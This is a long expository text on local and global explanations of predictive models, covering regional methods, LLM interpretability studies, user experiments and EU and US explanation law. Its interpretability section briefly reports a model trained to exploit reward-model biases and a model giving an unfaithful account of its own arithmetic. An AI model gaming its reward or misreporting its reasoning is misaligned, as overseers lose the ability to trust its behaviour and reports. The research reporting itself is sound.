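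A regional explanation can also miss small groups. GRANITE's usual settings require at least 20 cases per region, or 2% of the 1,000 cases in the rental experiment. If 1% of applicants lived in district B, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, too few to form a region. CALM keeps a set of regions only if it explains at least one more percentage point of the variance in the black box's outputs. In the lender example, that would rule out separate income curves if fewer than about 0.25% of applicants lived in B.

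A larger sample or a lower minimum would help, and a regulator could require a separate curve for any group it was concerned about, whatever its size. The main experiments with GADGET, GRANITE and CALM do not test how well these remedies work. They measure the overall spread or disagreement that remains, or the accuracy of the predictions, and a small group has little influence on any of these.

### Do the same regions recur?

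Herbinger and colleagues tested how stable the regions are by simulating 30 samples from a process much like the lender's, in which one feature reverses the effect of another, and training a new model on each. GADGET's first split used the correct feature every time when the correlation between the two features was 0.7 or lower. At a correlation of 0.9, the version with ICE curves picked the wrong feature for 30% of the neural networks, because those curves relied on unrealistic inputs. The version with accumulated local effects always picked the right one.

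The number of regions varied more. In another simulation with five true regions, when the model was XGBoost, GADGET found 2 to 7 regions with ICE curves and 3 to 15 with accumulated local effects.

CALM's developers tested its stability on real data by training it five times on each of their 24 datasets, leaving out a different fifth of the cases each time. For 71% of the 376 features, all five versions either split on the same features in the same order or made no split. This figure probably overstates how stable the regions are. CALM considers splits for only about half the features, so much of the agreement may come from features it never tried to split. Any two of the five training sets also shared three quarters of their cases.

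These tests retrained the model each time, so the variation they found matters to a scientist who wants to use the regions to learn about the world. A regulator auditing one fixed model should see less variation, because only the sample of cases would change.

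## The same choice in explaining large language models

A large language model takes a piece of text, called a prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It produces longer answers one token at a time. The choice between local and global explanations is the same as for a lender's model. A user may want a local explanation of why the model gave one answer, while a developer may want a global explanation of how it behaves on all text. Partial dependence does not carry over directly, so the methods have to differ.

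For each point on a partial dependence curve for income, we give every applicant the same income and average the scores. Text has no columns like income. If we treat the third word of a prompt as a feature and always set it to "not", "I can definitely help" becomes "I can not help", which reverses the meaning, but "The capital of France is" becomes "The capital not France is", which is nonsense. An average over such prompts would not be useful. Trying every alternative is also impossible, since a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could receive about $10^{94}$ different prompts of 20 tokens. Partial dependence works only when all the prompts follow a template, such as a form with blanks for age and income, because the blanks then act as columns.

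Researchers have looked inside large language models, either to trace the computation behind one answer or to describe what an internal component does on all text. They have also asked models to explain their own decisions.

### Tracing one answer through a replacement model

A typical language model has many layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position. The neurons in the MLPs are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked around this problem.

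1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using millions of new components. Penalise it for activating many of them at once, so that only a few are active at each position.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model, a surrogate for the inside of the original.
3. Choose one prompt. Fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output was wrong.
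4. Calculate how much each active component contributes to each later one, and draw the contributions as arrows. This drawing is the attribution graph.
5. Remove the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of components by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
6. Label the remaining components by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
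7. Suppress or activate some of the components in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The contribution of a component $s$ to a later component $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The contributions add up because step 3 fixes the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues call the components "features", but they are parts of the computation, unlike input features such as income.

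*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed components for Dallas activating components for Texas, which combined with components for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas components in the original model and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

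### How well the replacement matches the original

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token was the same as the original model's. With the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model, the two matched on 50% of prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, and excluding the easier tokens probably lowered the figure. The figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose larger transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%, compared with 12% for the small model's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, still cites the 50% figure.

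*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the match is exact by construction on the single prompt that a graph explains, because the corrections absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. We could correct the flat line fitted to the invented lender's scores in the same way. The line gives Ana 0.50, and a correction of -0.10 would give her real score of 0.40, but the result still would not show that her income or district mattered.

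A better measure is Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score, which is how much of the graph's influence on the answer comes from the words of the prompt rather than from corrections that nobody can interpret. In one of their examples, the score was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for an older kind of transcoder. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source version of the method, reports scores of about 0.8 on two much smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

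Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging their own method, and the cases they published are successes. Anthropic also acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts.

Fixing the attention patterns causes some failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three years, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a component that responds to the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention. In another example, the prompt was a disguised request for malicious software, and almost everything in the graph at the disguised words was a correction.

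A replacement model can also match the original's outputs yet work differently inside. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that researchers judge a transcoder by its outputs, so they would count two different mechanisms as equally faithful if they always gave the same results. Rudin's objection to surrogates is the same, and it is correct about matching outputs. The California experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the original model's answer, which no one could have predicted from matching outputs alone.

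These experiments are a coarse test. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several components at once and chose the layer at which the change had the largest effect. When they suppressed one component and measured the effect on another, that effect had a rank correlation of 0.72, across many pairs, with the influence shown in the graph. One layer after a disturbance, the replacement model's response was similar to the original's, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore useful for finding mechanisms to test, but less reliable as complete accounts of a computation.

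### Descriptions that failed on other text

An attribution graph relies on labels such as "Texas", and each label is a claim about what a component does on text in general. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed that such claims can easily be wrong in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They fed sentences from four datasets to BERT, an earlier language model, and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron.

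In text from a question-and-answer website, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events. In novels, they were about characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone using only one of these datasets would have found a clear meaning for the neuron that did not hold on the others.

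Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two people looked for patterns in the top sentences for randomly chosen neurons, and both found one in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for random groups of sentences. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT represents similar sentences by similar numbers, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space these numbers define. The highest-scoring sentences within a region therefore tend to resemble one another, even if the neuron does not represent what they share. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

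In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with simplified versions of a model. They trained small language models to predict which closing bracket came next in sequences of nested brackets. They then simplified the attention in the second layer, for example by using only four numbers for each position.

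The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns like those in training, but it often differed from the original on new patterns, where the original was still almost always right. A researcher who relied on the simplification would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns. Another simplification, which made attention focus on a single position, would have led to an overestimate, because it did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

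Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with models that predict the next character of computer code. Simplified models matched the originals less well on programming languages the originals had not seen in training, but there was no such gap for more deeply nested code in the familiar language. All of these models were small, and they simplified only one part of a model at a time. The results show that fidelity on familiar inputs does not guarantee fidelity on other inputs, but they do not show how large the gap would be in a commercial model.

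Researchers do not agree on what counts as an interpretability illusion. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping part of a model's internal activity in an experiment can also create illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition would also classify intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. The dispute does not affect the results for BERT, because they concern patterns that changed with the dataset.

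### Do newer components have one meaning?

Transcoders are meant to produce components that are easier to interpret than neurons, and they often do, but the components can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and found no component that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders, which capture more of the computation, tended to have less general components.

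Labels can also be wrong. Addition is a rare case where researchers can check a component on every input of interest, since there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues found they had made many mistakes when labelling components from sample texts alone. For example, they thought one component detected sums ending in 5, but it detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9, so it would not respond to 7 + 8.

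Even that corrected label covers only arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the same component active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In the citations, the model can predict the year a journal volume was published by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. These cases involve addition, so the label generalised better than the ones for neuron 221, although nobody could have guessed where else the component would be active.

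A change in a component's behaviour between datasets can also be informative. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. In ordinary text, one component was active almost only in passages about a fictional study of those biases. But it was active on all 100 short questions and statements in a test set when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, and on only one of them without that format.

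Someone who labelled this component from ordinary text would have missed its role in conversations. Lindsey and colleagues think that training tied the biases to the model's role as an assistant. In one test, suppressing this and related components reduced the model's probability of adding an unrequested rhyme to a poem from about 48% to 12%.

Two papers from 2026 repeat the warning about datasets. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that the choice of dataset biases which components researchers find, and that people then overinterpret those components. It adds that failing to find a component does not prove that the model lacks the corresponding concept, since the researchers may have looked in the wrong layer. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* studied sparse autoencoders, a related way of finding components, on images and concludes that their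 training does not guarantee how the components behave on unfamiliar data.

### Averaging connections over many prompts

The nearest equivalent of partial dependence inside a language model is a connection between two components that holds on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a fixed weight, $V_{st}$, for the direct path from component $s$ to component $t$. Many of the largest weights make no sense because they join components that are never active together on real text. Partial dependence has a similar problem with unrealistic inputs.

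To reduce the problem, they multiply the weight by a measure of how often the two components are active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

The averages run over a large collection of text. If $s$ and $t$ are never active together, the result is 0, however large the weight. More of the remaining connections make sense, but the formula can miss important ones. If $s$ switches $t$ off completely whenever $s$ is active, the two are never active together, so the formula gives 0. It also leaves out effects that pass through attention.

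Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they looked only at components active on addition problems. Most of the connections between these components were easy to interpret, and the connections showed how the model handles the whole set of sums rather than a single one. Limiting the explanation to addition is the same compromise as explaining a lender's model region by region.

### Asking a model to explain itself

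Asking a model how it reached an answer would be much easier than tracing its computation, if its reports were reliable. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. Asked how, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The attribution graph instead showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit, with the two results then combined. The model's explanation was plausible, but probably not faithful to the computation.

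A model's counterfactual explanation is easier to check, since one query is enough. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models this way: Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and four models with public weights.

The models had three tasks:

- predict from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000
- predict from four features whether a house costs more than $1.5 million
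- predict from four features whether a person has heart disease

Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs. Mayne and colleagues turned every input into a sentence and recorded each model's prediction, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse it. They then asked the model to alter the input so that it would predict the opposite, and submitted this altered version, the counterfactual, in a new conversation. They measured distance on a scale from 0 to 1 and recorded how much farther the model's counterfactual was from the original input than the nearest one.

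When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always suggested changes that reversed the prediction, but these were far larger than necessary. Their suggestions usually changed too little to reverse the prediction when they were asked for the smallest possible change. On the income task, the average share of suggestions that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. For o3, it fell from 100% on all three tasks to around 40%. The table shows o3's other results.

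| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any counterfactual: average excess distance | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Any counterfactual: found the nearest | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest change: average excess distance, if it worked | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Smallest change: found the nearest | 26% | 24% | 18% |

To get a house above $1.5 million, o3 often chose the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Suppose a language model had learned the invented lender's rule and had to explain to Ana why she was refused. It could truthfully tell her that she needed an income of 1, the highest possible, but that would be almost useless because 0 is enough. An answer of -0.2 would sound more helpful but would be false, because she would still score only 0.42 with that income.

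Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the trade-off, which remained when they changed the definition of distance or reworded the request. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since o3 always picked the nearest option when given four to choose from. They read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning and found no attempt to work out what the model itself would predict. Telling the model to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%. They suggest that training gives models no incentive to predict their own behaviour in a separate conversation.

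They also tested another model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 50 wordings of the income task. Its predictions were stable except close to the boundary between the two answers, and 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed with every wording. But the nearest counterfactuals lie at that boundary, so even a correct one might stop working if somebody phrased the question differently, as Ana's might if the lender retrained its model.

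These tasks are far simpler than most uses of language models, and the models are no longer the newest. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reported more encouraging results. Larger models were much better at producing changes that reversed their own predictions, and the changes generally stayed close to the original text. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship with a model's general ability. The two studies measure different things, though, because a change can be close to the original and still be larger than necessary. Finding the nearest counterfactual requires a complete list of possible inputs, like the one Mayne and colleagues used. It is not yet known whether the newest models would do better on their test.

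Self-explanations may also be useful without locating the boundary exactly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they help predict a model's behaviour. It tests them on similar cases from real datasets instead of artificial ones. Random insertions often produce irrelevant text, and changing one thing at a time can miss interactions. An explanation could improve such predictions and still be wrong about the smallest change to one person's case.

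When a decision depends on a few clearly defined inputs, a program can search for the nearest counterfactual, as it would for any black box, so nobody needs to rely on the model's own explanation. The search is harder for free text because the number of possible changes is enormous. In that case, a counterfactual that the model generates can serve as a suggestion to check in a new conversation.

### What one prompt shows about the whole model

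A checked counterfactual describes the model's response to two prompts. An attribution graph describes in more detail how the model processes one prompt, but its scope is no wider. Changing a word in the prompt can change the attention patterns and corrections, so the new prompt needs its own graph.

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs". The Dallas graph and the experiments on it support the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku can combine two facts internally. They count against the claim that it only recalls memorised sentences, just as Ben's refusal disproved the claim that a higher income always helps. They do not show how often the model combines facts this way, and even on the Dallas prompt the model also used the direct path to Austin.

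Prompts with the same meaning can have different explanations. Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 components that seemed to work across languages. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The evidence supports a shared mechanism, but the graph for one prompt would not have shown which parts were shared.

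Missing components are hard to interpret too. In about half of the rhyming poems that researchers examined, Claude 3.5 Haiku's components for the last word of a line were active before the line began. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant components.

A claim about how a model handles many prompts should be tested on many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems and activated components for "rabbit" or "green" before the model wrote the last line. The model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. This is good evidence that such components can determine how a line ends in poems of this kind, but it does not show that the model plans 70% of its rhymes, because the researchers activated the components themselves.

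## What affected people, auditors and courts can do with each kind of explanation

An explanation can be true of a model and still not help the person who receives it, because different tasks need different information. A refused applicant wants to dispute or reverse a decision, an auditor wants to find faults in the model, and a regulator may have to decide whether a company can use the model.

### Understanding a refusal

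Bove (2023), in *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems*, tested counterfactuals on 109 people who knew little about AI or finance. They read about a freelance designer whose loan application had failed a model's credit check. One group saw a single counterfactual, another saw many (the program had generated 23), and a third saw many and had tools for sorting and comparing them.

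Everyone answered the same seven questions about the counterfactual that all the groups had seen. The average score was 4.2 with one counterfactual and 5.1 with many, a statistically significant difference. Adding sorting tools did not raise the score further (5.0). The extra examples seem to have helped people understand what a counterfactual is, which supports Wachter and colleagues' advice to give people several.

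Some of the counterfactuals increased the applicant's savings, while others reduced them. Both kinds can be true of a model in which larger savings do not always help, but the applicant cannot learn why from either. The seven questions also tested only whether people understood the explanation, not whether Swann could have used it to get a loan.

In *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, Delaunay (2024) compared three kinds of local explanation: counterfactuals, LIME, and rules that list conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. The 280 participants saw a model's predictions about either obesity or reoffending, and a control group saw no explanations. After each prediction, they ticked the features they thought the model had used.

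In the obesity task, about 90% of the features that a typical participant ticked after seeing a rule were in the rule. The figure was a little over 50% for LIME and about 30% for counterfactuals, which was no better than with no explanation. Delaunay found that people who saw counterfactuals noticed the features in them, but he thinks they also ticked others based on their own ideas about what causes obesity.

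People can learn from counterfactuals even if they score poorly on Delaunay's measure, which marks their answers against the features in the explanation rather than everything the model used. Suppose Ana learns that a higher income would have got her the loan, and ticks both income and district as features the model used. She would score 50%, although the lender's model does use both. A rule has an advantage on this measure because it lists everything needed for the prediction, whereas a counterfactual lists only what would have to change. The results show that people rightly do not treat a counterfactual as a complete list.

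How well people felt they understood the model did not correlate with how well they picked out the features. Some people in the control group commented on the quality of the explanation, although they had not received one. A company therefore cannot show that its letters work by asking customers whether they found them clear.

The study offers little evidence on whether explanations help people notice a model's errors. In the obesity task, people who saw counterfactuals or no explanation were more inclined to switch to the model's answer after disagreeing with it, although this also depended on whether the explanation was text or a chart. Delaunay counted every switch, whether or not the model was right, and the model was wrong in 22% of test cases, so some people who switched may have given up a correct answer.

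### Predicting the effect of a change

An applicant who wants to reverse a decision has to know which way to change a feature. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether 80 online workers could work this out, with 20 workers for each type of explanation. Participants saw a case and the model's output, and judged whether the output would rise if a particular feature increased. They practised on 15 cases with feedback and then answered 15 more without it.

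People who saw LIME explanations got 69% right, compared with 41% for those who saw SHAP values and 49%, about chance, for those who saw no explanation. With only 20 people per group, the LIME figure could be off by 12 percentage points either way. LIME's advantage over the other two groups was still statistically significant, but the difference between SHAP and no explanation was not.

The invented lender's model shows why SHAP did not help. Income has a Shapley value of -0.05 for both Ana and Ben, but a higher income would raise her score and lower his. The value measures how much income contributed compared with the average, not what would happen if income changed. A linear surrogate fitted close to each of them would have an income slope of 0.4 for Ana and -0.4 for Ben, provided that each neighbourhood stays within the applicant's own district. The sign of the slope correctly indicates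 whether a higher income would raise or lower the score.

Chen and colleagues also trained a program to answer the same questions from the same information. If the program fails, the explanation probably does not contain the answer. If it succeeds where people fail, the explanation contains the answer but people cannot find it. With enough practice cases, the program was right almost every time with LIME, but only about 65% of the time with SHAP and 60% with no explanation. SHAP therefore gave users little useful information, while many LIME users missed information they had been given.

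A fourth group got 46% right with an additive model, the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends, but they saw only each feature's contribution to one case. With the model's full curve for a feature, they could have looked up whether it rises or falls, so the result does not count against her proposal. A readable model loses much of its advantage if a company shows people only the part that concerns their own decision.

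LIME also did best in an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal, which Chen and colleagues used for comparison. People correctly predicted a model's output 71% of the time without explanations, 76% with rules and 82% with LIME. The margins of error overlap, so the benefit may be small.

Chen and colleagues did not include counterfactuals in their own experiment. A counterfactual shows which way to change a feature, but only for the features it changes. Ana can learn from her letter that she should aim for a higher income, but not which way to change the other features.

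### Disputing a decision

Lawyers who advise people on disputing decisions may want different things from an explanation than the people in these experiments. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to assess four explanations of a refused loan as if they were advising the bank. Nine experts completed the questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

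The experts preferred local explanations to the global one, a chart of averaged SHAP values. They found the chart hard to understand and unsuitable for exercising a customer's rights, because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. One expert could not see how to use it to argue that somebody was creditworthy.

The experts had mixed opinions of the local explanations. Counterfactuals let customers check that the bank had entered their data correctly, and one expert thought they would please customers who wanted to improve their finances and reapply. The same expert said they did not help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Local SHAP charts confused several experts, but one thought customers could use them to decide what to ask about further, even without fully understanding them. Disputing a decision may therefore take less understanding than reversing it, because a person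 can ask a bank to justify its use of a feature without knowing which value would have been good enough.

In half of the refusals in the questionnaire, the model had wrongly classed the customer as high-risk, but this made little difference to what the experts wanted to know. An explanation of a mistaken refusal can look just like an explanation of a correct one, because both describe the model, not whether the customer would have repaid. A customer can spot a wrong entry in her file, but even a faithful explanation won't show her that the model has misjudged people like her.

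This was a small group of volunteers, and only four of them assessed one of the methods. State and colleagues do not claim that their results hold for lawyers in general, and they could not say that any of the four explanations complied with EU law.

### What the law requires for individual decisions

When a computer makes a decision without human involvement, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right to have a human step in, to give their point of view and to contest the decision, as State and colleagues explain. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in its recitals, the introductory text, so scholars have argued about whether that right exists. France and Hungary have written such a right into their own laws.

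An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a court found Dun & Bradstreet had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The case went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people in her position are entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made that enables them to understand and challenge it.

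In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that giving people a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it could be enough to tell them how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual, so a local explanation is the natural way to comply.

The suggestion does not specify how many variations a company has to describe. If one is enough, the lender can describe a change in Ana's income and leave out her district, and she may never find a reason to challenge the use of her district. Even if the lender mentioned both in its letter, she would not learn whether the model is accurate or how it treats other people.

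The GDPR also protects trade secrets, but State and colleagues cite official guidelines under which companies cannot use this protection to withhold all information. Counterfactuals ease the conflict between secrecy and explanation because they reveal little about the model. For the same reason, they give a court little evidence for judging a customer's claim that the model as a whole is unfair.

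Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation's decision seriously affects them. It covers certain decisions made on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, including decisions that use credit scores. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision. The explanation must be local, but Article 86 does not require a particular form, such as a counterfactual or a list of contributions.

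Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, but it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so refused applicants may have to wait until December 2027 to rely on it.

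In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give applicants the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used, but under the official commentary the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

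Ana's and Ben's letters could therefore give the same reason, "income". Ben would probably assume that he earned too little, when in fact a higher income would lower his score further. The two counterfactuals would at least have shown that the lender treats them differently.

The commentary also suggests ways to choose the principal reasons, such as comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for other applicants. This suits a scorecard that adds up separate points for each factor. The invented lender's model has no separate points for income, because the effect of income depends on district. The lender could use Shapley values instead, but these would change with which applicants it used for comparison. The applicant would never see that choice, even if the reasons in the letter were accurate.

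### Generalising from one decision

People may also misuse a local explanation by applying it to everyone. Bove tested for this in a separate study of car insurance, using SHAP values for the price a model calculated for a 43-year-old woman and her 21-year-old daughter. The 80 participants answered 22 questions, including whether a feature would probably have affected somebody else's price differently.

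Participants used one of four versions of the explanation. Some versions included background information about the model and insurance. Some let people change one feature, keeping the rest the same, to see how the price would change, which is the calculation behind an ICE curve. Bove hoped that exploring prices this way would help people see that the explanation was local.

People who could explore alternatives did not score higher. They got 14.7 questions right on average, compared with 15.1 for those who could not. Background information raised the average from 14.3 to 15.5, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Exploration did make people more satisfied, which is another reason not to judge explanations by how much people like them.

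These scores combine questions about other people with questions about which features affected the price and in which direction. They show that the extra information did not noticeably improve participants' overall understanding, but not how many participants wrongly generalised.

One of Delaunay's participants liked the explanations but did not understand "why the AI kept selecting different criteria to assess each individual". The model was the same throughout, but LIME gives different weights to different cases. Someone who expects one set of criteria may decide that the model is inconsistent, or may take the criteria from one case as the rule for everyone. Stating that the explanation applies only to this decision would address the misunderstanding, but Bove's results suggest that companies should test whether people understand this statement.

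### Finding a fault in a model

An auditor can sometimes find a fault from a single local explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues became suspicious of their classifier after seeing it rely on words from the message header in one post. Other faults show up only across many cases.

Chen and colleagues tested a fault of this kind, using data on who earns more than $50,000. In some versions of the data, they replaced the ages of 10% of the higher earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. A model trained on these data could learn that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to earn a lot. A plot of many people could show a strange jump at that age, even though one 38-year-old's explanation might look ordinary.

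The 80 participants in this experiment judged whether the data contained the fault. Each saw scatter plots that pooled explanations for 1,000 cases at a time. Chen and colleagues also gave their program different numbers of cases. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Information | Program, 1 case | Program, 10 cases | Program, 100 cases | Program, 1,000 cases | People, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
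| SHAP values | 63% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Contributions in an additive model | 65% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 55% | 57% | 65% | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 58% | 57% | 58% | 67% | 41% |

One explanation was hardly better than none, but a hundred SHAP explanations contained nearly all the information the program needed. The auditor therefore needs a view of the whole model, but can build it from local explanations. Pooling them preserves differences between cases that averaging would remove. If Chen and colleagues had shown only the average size of each feature's SHAP values, the jump at 38 would not have been visible.

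The ranking of SHAP and LIME also depended on the task. LIME was best for predicting what would happen if a feature changed, but SHAP was much better than LIME for finding the fault. A study that finds one explanation method "more useful" therefore has to specify what people used it for.

Online workers with a little practice who were given SHAP values still missed the fault, or saw one that was not there, about a third of the time. Professional developers might do better, but an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues gives reason for doubt. According to Chen and colleagues, only four of the 11 participants in Kaur's study mentioned the missing-value fault when they explored a model with SHAP or an additive model, and three mentioned a fault caused by redundant features. Kaur's study asked participants to suggest possible problems themselves, which is closer to an auditor's job than answering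 a yes-or-no question about a known fault.

These experiments tested for errors in the training data. An auditor who suspects discrimination has a more specific question, such as how often an applicant's district changes the decision. To answer it, the auditor would switch the district of each applicant in a representative sample and count how many decisions change. In the lender's model, nearly all decisions would change, because the scores in the two districts are on opposite sides of the threshold at every income except 0.

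### Approving a model before use

A regulator deciding whether to approve a model needs a global explanation, because no applicants have been refused yet and the regulator has to judge how the model will treat people in general. The legal experts' dislike of global explanations does not count against using them here, because State and colleagues asked only whether the explanations would help a customer.

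Studies disagree on whether global explanations help people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that they improved understanding and kept people from trusting the model too much in some studies, but added to people's workload without improving their performance in others. The survey links the difference to the task. Global explanations helped when people had to judge a prediction, such as the risk of reoffending, and could not easily see how the data led to it, but not when people could check the prediction by reading a text.

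An insurance or credit model is more like the reoffending example, so the survey gives some support for showing regulators how the whole model behaves. The support is indirect because the people in those studies were assessing individual predictions, not deciding whether to approve a model.

US state insurance regulators already ask for global explanations of tree-based models in the form of feature plots, following guidance from their coordinating body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. A regulator can use these plots to check whether predicted risk rises and falls where it should, and ask the insurer to justify anything odd. This is a reasonable first check that letters to individual customers could not replace.

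Plots of one feature at a time do not show how features interact. The invented lender's income curve is flat, so a regulator would see no reason to question it. The regulator could also ask for plots of pairs of features, but a model with 20 features has 190 pairs, and some interactions involve three or more features. It would be more practical to ask for the spread of the individual lines around each curve. The regulator could then concentrate on the features with the largest spread, and ask separately about any small group that the overall figure might hide.

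The plots also don't show whether the model is accurate. A model that predicts badly can produce a smooth, sensible curve, and an odd curve may reflect a real pattern in the claims. The regulator also needs to compare predictions with outcomes, overall and for particular groups.

The GDPR guidelines that State and colleagues cite suggest that lenders tell refused applicants that they regularly test their scoring methods for fairness and accuracy. A refused applicant such as Ana cannot verify that statement from her own letter, however accurate the letter is. A regulator with access to the model and its results could verify it, but only for the version it examined, so the lender would have to repeat the tests whenever it retrained the model.
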